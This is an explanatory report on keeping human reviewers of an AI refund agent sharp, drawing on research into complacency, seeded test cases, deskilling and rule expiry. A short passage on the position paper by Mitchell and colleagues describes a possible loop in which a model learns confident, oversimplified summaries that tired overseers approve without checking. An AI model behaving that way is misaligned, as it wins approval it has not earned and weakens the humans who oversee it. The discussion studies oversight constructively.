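A reviewer who checks an AI agent's work forms a view of how reliable the agent is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the monitor caught stayed constant, either low or high. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor stayed constant were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose monitor kept changing.

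This did not happen when people only had to check the monitor; they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the monitor was. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not prevent it.

The refund agent is a steady system because it applies the same 140 rules every day. The company can't make a live agent less reliable to keep people alert, but it can give reviewers an hour with no other work. Reviewers who check sampled requests between phone calls are much like the participants who were steering. But those participants had to notice a failure as it happened, so the experiment may overstate the problem for reviewers, who can reread a file.

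### When the idea of a problem widens

Other experiments have found that people broaden what they count as a problem when problems become rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

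The same happened with more complex judgments. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. One ambiguous proposal would give participants a plant as a remedy for itching, although the plant causes itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start.

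Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Each of 51 people judged two series of dots in which the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. In one series, the computer told them after every dot whether they were right. With this feedback, people called fewer dots blue as blue became rare, and without it they called more dots blue.

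Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever information they have. Without feedback, they know only their own answers, so when they notice that they keep answering "no", they suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and relax. With feedback, they also see their mistakes. Most of these are false alarms when blue dots are rare, so people become more cautious. This caution can last after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, which used shapes, people who did the series with feedback first did not widen their idea of the target in the later series without feedback.

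Feedback is not the whole explanation, because radiologists in the clinic missed rare cancers even though they rarely learn straight away whether they were right. The type of task probably matters too. A radiologist has to find something small in a large image, while Levari's students judged something they could see plainly. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people without feedback neither missed more targets when targets were rare nor began to count more things as targets.

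Reviewing a refund file involves both searching and judging. For example, the reviewer has to notice that the delivery photograph shows a different door, and then decide whether that is suspicious enough to refuse the claim. As fraud becomes rarer, the same reviewer may therefore overlook more hidden discrepancies and also object to more borderline claims.

### Seventy-five sampled requests or five escalated ones

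The experiments on rare targets apply fairly directly to the sampled requests, because a reviewer looks through dozens of files that are nearly all fine. Feedback at the refund desk also encourages misses, because reviewers hear about their wrong objections but seldom about the errors they overlook. If Lyu and colleagues are right about how people use feedback, this imbalance should make reviewers object less and less.

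The five escalated requests are different because the agent's rules do not settle them, so many will contain a real difficulty. In month 1, reviewers refused only nine of the 160 missing-parcel claims, so grounds for refusal were already rare. A falling escalation rate can make the remaining work more varied, and the rare-target effect may then be weaker than it was in month 1. But the effect would return if the agent mostly escalated harmless requests and reviewers got used to approving them.

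Widening is more plausible for these five. If standing rules already deal with the crudest false claims, the worst claim a reviewer sees in month 18 may be milder than one that seemed ordinary in month 1. The reviewer may then refuse customers the desk would once have paid. But Levari's experiments covered hundreds of judgments in one sitting, and none of the experiments described here tested people who made about one judgment a week. After a week of other work, a reviewer may have no recent cases in mind to compare with the new one.

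The vigilance research also doesn't apply to reviewers who aren't watching anything. A reviewer can concentrate on one refund for ten minutes, even in a dull week. With so few cases, the greater danger is that reviewers get out of practice and stop knowing what customers are claiming, and asking them to concentrate harder doesn't help with either problem.

### Checking after a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an AI coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with the agent's help, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent solved one task correctly. Its code for another contained an error that the automatic checks caught, and its code for the remaining task contained a silent defect, which the checks missed.

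Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often the checks could not have exposed the error. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

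In 34 of the 43 tasks where the participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't find out how well reviewers check by asking how sure they are. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

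A visible failure seemed to make people check better, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants fixed it 12 times out of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%).

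Showing people their results may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants learned which of their three solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect more often, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant saw their results, leaving no comparison group. The agent also made an error in two tasks out of three, so the study is evidence that people miss hidden errors even when errors are common. A refund reviewer who hasn't seen an error for months may well do worse.

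### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer, placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have used seeded cases for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, threat image projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

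Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. This is only moderate evidence, because airports that adopt the system may differ from others in other ways. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works now.

Their own experiments were better controlled, though much simpler. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 test displays, each containing a T, into 250 real ones made the students better at finding the Ts in the real displays without increasing false alarms.

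In the next experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the test displays contained the same letter, the students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had most often seen in tests. Seeding refund files with false missing-parcel claims would therefore probably not help reviewers notice wrongly refused customers.

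The gains were moderate. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most tests rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. If the refund reviewers improved by as much, they would find an average of 2.4 of the three missed cases in a monthly sample of 300, up from 2.1, or about one more error every four months. At a desk of this size, the stronger reason to use seeded cases is that they show how much reviewers overlook.

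Suppose the company adds 30 seeded requests to the monthly 300. An error is present in 20 of the 30, and reviewers catch 16 of those errors. The estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. If reviewers found no errors in the 300 real requests, the upper bound on missed cases is 125 a month with s at 80%, but nearly 180 with s at 56%. After six months with the same success rate, the interval for s narrows to roughly 72% to 87%.

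### How often to seed and how to hide the tests

The right number of seeded cases depends on their purpose. Evans and colleagues wanted to measure how radiologists normally performed, so they had to avoid changing what the radiologists expected. They inserted so few images that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. A company that wants to improve detection needs to seed enough cases to change what reviewers expect. Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the refund example, the 30 seeded requests would raise the share with errors from 1% to 7%. This increase is probably enough to affect how reviewers work, so the estimate of s would hold only while the seeding continues.

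Seeded requests should be spread through the month because the effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. With only 20 faulty ones, it makes sense to concentrate on the few kinds of error that would do the most harm, since testing 20 kinds once each would give no useful estimate for any of them. The selection should change every few months.

The best test cases are real errors that the company has already found. Evans and colleagues gave each inserted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and reference number but kept the true year of birth. Half the inserted mammograms were normal, so even a radiologist who recognised a test would not have known the answer. The refund company should likewise change the names and order numbers, keep a plausible purchase history, and include some sound decisions. Each faulty file must also contain something that a careful reviewer could find. A locker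 return with a normal record would test only whether the reviewer asks someone to open the parcel.

Errors that somebody has already found are likely to be easier to catch than those nobody has found, so s is probably lower for real missed cases than for seeded ones. Evans and colleagues reduced this problem by including cancers that radiologists had missed the first time. The refund company could seed errors that were discovered only when someone phoned the customer.

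Caruso and colleagues found that giving people feedback after every case strengthened the rare-target effect. Most such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on test displays and still recommend it, particularly after a miss. In their fourth experiment, only the frequently tested letter benefited without feedback, but the other letter also improved slightly when feedback was given. A refund reviewer who misses a seeded error should therefore see it soon afterwards, along with the check that would have exposed it, but doesn't need a message after each sound request.

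A test must never affect a real customer. The company can hide the list of seeded requests from reviewers and have ordinary program code stop every request on it before any payment or email goes out, whatever the reviewer decided. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that an image was a test only when the radiologists tried to file a final abnormal report. The code should also exclude seeded requests from the escalation rate, the estimate of missed cases, and the past rulings that the company uses to draft new rules. Someone should compare the stopped requests with the list every day, because a real customer whose request was listed by mistake would never get an answer.

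### Reviewers who expect to be tested

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported doing so, but each saw only about eight inserted images in nine months. A refund reviewer would see nearly 70 seeded requests in that time and might notice, for instance, that their order numbers are never consecutive. The company can check by occasionally asking reviewers, after a session, which requests they think were tests. If they pick seeded requests more often than real ones, they are recognising some of the tests, and the estimate of s is too high.

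Reviewers can know that the company uses tests, as long as they can't tell which requests are tests. The radiologists had given written consent to the study. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* suspected "a trap" after seeing the first results and reported checking more thoroughly from then on. A reviewer who suspects a test must still decide the request as if it were real, and the system should show the answer only afterwards.

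Seeding works largely by giving reviewers a false idea of how common errors are. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, test displays improved detection even when nothing marked them as tests, apparently because people came to expect more targets. Seeding may also lead to more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Becker's students raised hardly any false alarms, but the letters in their task, L and T, are hard to confuse. At the refund desk, a false alarm leads to a second opinion, which is manageable for sampled requests. It would be more serious if reviewers began to refuse honest customers.

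Some researchers have changed people's expectations by telling them they had missed targets that did not exist. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report too many cancers. Seeding is more honest because every error a reviewer hears about was really in a file. Reviewers who discovered that their employer had invented mistakes would have good reason to ignore all later feedback.

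A company might get more from having a second person read some requests than from spending the same effort on seeded ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Two readers also find real errors, whereas every seeded request adds work on a made-up case. But a seeded error that both readers miss would reveal a blind spot they share. A desk with time for both methods could have two people read a small part of the sample and include some seeded requests in it.

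Seeding can also help with escalated requests, though there is less evidence for it. Giving each of the four reviewers one test a month would make 48 tests a year. If they decided all 48 correctly, the company could be 95% confident that they get at least 94% of such requests right. Some tests should reuse requests from month 1 that reviewers found hard, with new names and dates. If reviewers now refuse claims that they used to grant, and neither the policy nor the facts behind it have changed, they have probably come to see more claims as suspicious.

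## Preserving the skill that review depends on

Reviewers who now decide old test requests differently may be out of practice rather than more suspicious. Each reviewer at the refund desk decided 500 requests in month 1 but only five in month 18.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, concerns industrial plants and aircraft. It describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

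Watching an automated system does not keep operators ready to take over. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly starts without that feel.

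In 1983, most of the people who monitored automated plants had previously run them by hand. In "Ironies of Automation", published that year, Bainbridge reports a worry that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the most investment in training. The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and includes no new experiment.

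The argument about knowledge applies to a refund desk, even though the work needs no fast reactions. Standing rules remove the most typical requests first, so reviewers are left with the least typical. Suppose an escalated claim includes a delivery scan from 21:40 and a photograph of a doormat. In month 1, a reviewer decided about 40 missing-parcel claims, paid nearly all of them, and knew whether late scans were common. In month 18, the same reviewer sees only unusual claims and can't tell whether a late scan is itself unusual. The 75 ordinary files that each reviewer gets every month through deliberate sampling therefore help reviewers remember what normal claims look like, as well as find errors.

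### Experienced doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the endoscopist, examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

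*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

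The patients may have changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the workload could have affected the doctors. The detection rate in examinations with AI during the later period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients, a change in workload or a general loss of skill could have lowered both later figures. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

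Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time probably don't explain the drop, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. The same reasoning makes skill loss over those months less likely. Their explanation is that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, and that might be quick to reverse. In reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, they called their work hypothesis-generating.

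A larger follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first.

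Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which makes their results uncertain.

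*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, in 4,712 matched patients at one centre, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve for other reasons over that much time. Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is, which seems right. The doctors in all these studies also kept examining hundreds of patients, whereas the refund reviewers have lost 99% of their cases.

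### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have gone much longer without practising some of their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots could still steer by hand. During arrival at an airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases on autopilot, 11 of 48 when steering by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and 7 of 48 when steering by hand without the display. These differences were not statistically significant, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without either aid.

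The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument. None still practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to navigate without it, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases. The average error in those five cases was 4,686 feet. When they steered by hand along a route the computer had planned, their altitude errors during arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet.

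Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. The sample was small, though, and nobody had tested the pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill each pilot had lost.

The pattern fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Refund review consists almost entirely of cognitive skills, so the aviation evidence is more concerning than the colonoscopy evidence.

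### New reviewers who never learn

A new reviewer at the refund desk may never acquire the skill that an expert can lose and perhaps recover with practice. At five requests a month, someone hired in month 18 would need more than eight years to decide 500 requests, the number each original reviewer decided in the first month.

Nobody knows how many refund requests a person must handle to become competent. For colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study estimating that trainees need 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to achieve adequate detection.

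Experiments suggest that access to an AI agent can make training worse, depending on how trainees use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the 52 developers then took a test without AI, and that those who had learned with it scored 17% lower and had not finished the learning task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but participants chose how to use it, so weaker learners may have delegated more.

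*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students with AI assistance and 26 without it. Immediately after the session, 48% of the assisted students could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the unassisted students. In a later test, 41% of the assisted students could recall nothing, compared with 4% of the unassisted students. The unassisted students worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may account for some of the difference, and recalling code is not a direct measure of the ability to write it.

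By contrast, an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, as summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. The same article reports trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between kinds of use are weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons, but they agree with each other. A trainee at the refund desk should decide a request first and then ask the agent to explain any disagreement.

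Trainees who do well with the agent's help may not have learned to review without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people systematically performed better while using AI than they did later without it. A company should therefore test trainees on files that don't show the agent's answer.

AI may also reduce practice in reviewing itself. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed 48 software developers. Eighteen gave a lower rating for how much they review colleagues' code when working with AI than without it, and none gave a higher one. These ratings are the developers' impressions rather than records of their work.

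### When the reviewers themselves leave

Twenty escalated requests a month, at ten minutes each, take less than three and a half hours. That is too little to justify four reviewers, so the company will give them other work or not replace those who leave. If each has a 20% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, an average of 1.3 of the four will remain after five years, with a 20% chance that none will.

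The company then loses what nobody wrote down, such as which courier depots used to scan parcels before delivering them. It still has all 140 rules and may have complete records of who approved them. But if a rule's results look strange, nobody can say whether they always did. The colonoscopy and flying studies can't measure this loss, because their participants were still in the job.

Sharing 20 escalations among four people also gives each of them little practice. One person could decide all 20 and stay somewhat more practiced, but the company would then depend on a single employee. It makes more sense to keep at least two people in practice and give them ordinary requests to decide as well.

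### Weak approvals that shape the system

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who supervise AI agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations and build up knowledge of the work, so their ability to judge the agent declines while the agent takes on more.

Training AI models on human feedback adds a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. Developers often treat approvals as a sign of success in this training, but a tired or out-of-practice overseer may approve a plan because it reads well. If training rewards such approvals, the model can learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. The overseer then gets even less practice at checking, and later approvals are even less useful as training data.

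This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop a potential one. Studies support some of its links, such as people's preference for AI models that agree with them, but the paper does not measure the whole loop in a working system. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. This difference is real but doesn't show that people can't adapt. The Norwegian colonoscopy results also give some reason to think that harm to experts can be small or temporary.

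A similar loop could arise at the refund desk without any retraining. Suppose reviewers who have forgotten what ordinary claims look like approve 59 requests of one kind because the agent's summaries sound reasonable. Because the 59 decisions match, the company drafts a standing rule from them. The draft passes a test against past decisions because those decisions contain the same mistakes. Under the new rule, reviewers then lose their remaining practice with such requests.

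Mitchell and colleagues would allow approvals as training data only if someone audits them against independent measures of oversight quality. The refund company could apply the same condition to rules by counting a decision towards a new rule only if the reviewer had recently done well on seeded cases.

### Practice, rotation and drills

Companies can keep reviewers in practice in several ways. At the refund desk, they might look like this:

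| Remedy | Example | Time for each reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding ordinary requests by hand | 25 requests a month that the agent leaves alone | About 2 hours a month | Some customers wait longer |
| Rotation through the underlying work | A day at the returns counter or on the phones | 4 days a year | Gives little practice in deciding |
| Drills on past cases | 20 old requests a month, with feedback | About 2 hours a month | The old answers may no longer be right |
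| Succession planning | A trainee who starts before an experienced reviewer leaves | Several months of part-time teaching | Expensive when the queue is nearly empty |

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. At the refund desk, ordinary code would pick 100 of the 10,000 requests at random each month and send them to the four reviewers before the agent acts. The reviewer would do the whole job, including any call to the customer, and see how the customer responds, unlike someone who rechecks a cleared request. The agent could work out its own answer in the background, so that a second person can look at any disagreement before the company refuses anyone.

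Alternating between working with and without AI may not be enough to preserve the skill. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI in the later period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. But those doctors were not doing exercises, and the study's design did not include feedback on what they had missed. Practice probably works better with feedback, since Bainbridge argues that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness.

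Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. A company could use these records to check whether the practice is working and to decide how often it is needed. The evidence from aviation gives only a rough idea of the frequency. Mengelkoch's pilots had lost cognitive skills after four months, so a yearly refresher is probably too rare. If reviewers handle a certain kind of request as well after three months without seeing it as they do after one month, the company can schedule practice on that kind every three months.

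Rotation keeps reviewers informed about the conditions that the rules describe. A reviewer who spent a day at the returns counter after the lockers arrived would have seen customers scanning their own parcels, and might have remembered the rule that relies on a scan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to reduce fatigue and overreliance, and they report no measurements of its effect on people who oversee AI agents. It takes only four days a year, so it is worth trying.

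Drills are the only way to practise situations that seldom occur. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for tasks that some of them will never perform for real. Bainbridge warns that static pictures are enough only for faults that show in a steady state, and that training should teach general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A refund drill should therefore sometimes present a whole week's requests in order, with one courier's scans gradually becoming unreliable. Reviewers who see only single files would never practise noticing the change. Someone should also check the old answers against current policy and facts, or the drill will teach reviewers to apply rules that have drifted.

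The company might also switch the agent off for half a day. About 165 requests would arrive, or 41 for each reviewer. At five minutes per request, each reviewer would need nearly three and a half hours. The exercise would show whether the staff can still run the desk and how large the backlog would grow in a longer failure.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider it essential to find out how many agents one expert can supervise before tiring or missing too many errors. A company would have to measure this number again from time to time, because it falls if the expert gets out of practice. They also want agents to ask for human verification when a request is allowed but ambiguous in its context. This would bring reviewers more hard cases, but they would still need ordinary ones for comparison.

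Together, the remedies would give a new reviewer 105 requests a month: five escalated, 75 sampled and 25 decided by hand. A trainee would then reach 500 in under five months instead of eight years. An experienced colleague should go through the disagreements with the trainee, so the company has to hire while it still has one, even though the queue is too short to require another reviewer.

### Which skills can go

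Some lost skills are not worth saving. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. For example, an endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

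It is hard to know in advance which abilities those are. In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they had AI. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching, and so risk missing growths that the AI doesn't mark. If so, doctors are giving up the searching skill they need when the AI is wrong.

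A company can stop maintaining a skill if nobody would need it when the agent stops or makes a mistake. It can also do so if it could regain the skill before the delay did serious harm, provided that the agent's mistakes would be noticed without that skill.

Reviewers at the refund desk can safely forget how to work out a partial refund by hand, because ordinary code can check the sum. They also don't need to remember every menu in the payment software, because the company can pause refunds for a day while somebody relearns them, which an aircraft crew could not do in flight. But they do need to be able to recognise a staged photograph of damage and to know what an ordinary missing-parcel claim looks like. They need both skills to notice when the agent is wrong, and a new reviewer would take months to learn them.

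*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes the stricter standard that an overseer should still be able to do the job without the AI. This is too strict for some work. For example, an engineer can test a network device after an agent has repaired it without being able to make the repair. But checking whether a refund decision was correct takes nearly the same knowledge as making it, so the standard is about right for refund reviewers. They should be able to decide any single request unaided, even though four people could never decide all 10,000.

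## Setting expiry dates for rules and reviewing them

Even a skilled reviewer will correct a standing rule only if something prompts them to look at it again. The refund company approved its missing-parcel rule in month 1. By month 18, nobody has a reason to reopen it unless a sample or a complaint happens to draw attention to it.

### Exceptions that stay in force

The best measurements of how long such decisions last come from computer security. Security teams write detection rules that search a company's logs for signs of an attack and alert an analyst. Many alerts are triggered by harmless activity, such as a backup program behaving like an intruder. The team can then add an exclusion, so that the detection rule no longer raises an alert in that situation. An exclusion works much like a standing rule at the refund desk.

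*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. In that time, 1,642 revisions added exclusions and 304 removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. An estimated 89.9% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three, so an exclusion that had lasted a year had about a 96% chance of lasting two more.

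Some exclusions stay in place long after they were meant to be replaced. One SigmaHQ rule detects programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022, a revision excluded every program in the "Program Files" folders. According to a comment in the rule, each organisation should replace the folder with the specific programs it uses. Three and a half years later, the shared collection still contained the same exclusion.

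Exclusions are riskier when no other rule in the collection covers the same attack technique, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no evidence that maintainers reconsidered these exclusions sooner (p = 0.49). Among them, 63 of 71 were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 where another rule covered the technique. A group of 71 is small enough to hide a moderate difference.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that analysts usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exclusion removes the alert that would have prompted its review. The timing fits this explanation, since 76% of withdrawals came within a year, perhaps while somebody still remembered the decision, but they did not measure what prompts reviews. Many exclusions may also have lasted because they were still right, and an analyst who rechecks an exclusion and keeps it leaves no trace in the revision history. So although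 the study found that people rarely withdraw exclusions, it did not establish how many they should have withdrawn.

Exclusions are also easier to add than to remove. Whoever is dealing with the unwanted alerts can add one in minutes. To remove it, someone has to find out why it exists, whether the reason still holds and what has come to depend on it, and usually no one is assigned to do this. One remedy Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose is to give each exclusion an expiry or review date.

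### Sunset laws in American states

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse unless someone renews it, so the rule can't stay in force just because nobody has objected to it. If everyone at the refund desk forgets about the missing-parcel rule, it expires and the claims go back to reviewers. The company will notice the extra work, and reviewers will see again what customers are claiming.

Legislators have used expiry dates for decades, mostly for government agencies. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces the idea to the Roosevelt administration, when William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested abolishing every agency within ten years of its creation. Douglas feared that industries would otherwise capture the agencies that regulated them. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982. Reviews are typically four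 to twelve years apart, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*.

By 1990, twelve of the 36 states had stopped using the process. According to a study McMurtry cites, they stopped because of the money and time reviews took, intense lobbying, low public participation, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. The states that reported success in a 1992 survey had switched from reviewing small licensing boards to reviewing major agencies, put less emphasis on closing them, and hired enough staff for thorough evaluations.

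Texas has one of the more successful programmes, although in 1993 its legislature nearly abolished the commission that runs it. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or consolidated, so about one review in six ended in abolition. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law, so agencies usually survive with changes. It estimates that it returns $17 for every dollar it receives, compared with an estimate of $42.50 in 2001. The commission calculates these figures itself, so neither is strong evidence.

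Renewal can become routine. In 2007, Texas legislators continued 14 agencies, abolished one, abolished another but moved its functions elsewhere, and extended one more for only two years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007). The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary by one of the researchers behind a 2025 study, argues that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive a review.

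That study associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years, with the gains tapering off after about five. The figure is too large to take at face value. It shrinks considerably when the analysis excludes states without a good comparison, and some groups of states show losses. Individual regulations are closer to the refund desk's rules than whole agencies are, but only four states adopted sunset clauses for them, and the evidence on those clauses is even more limited.

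The record of these laws gives some support for regular, well-staffed reviews, but little reason to expect that many rules will disappear. A refund rule has no employees or lobbyists to defend it, so it should be easier to let lapse than an agency. But the reviewers who would get extra requests if it lapsed, and a manager who wants a short queue, have a reason to keep it.

### Staff access, phone permissions and laboratory tests

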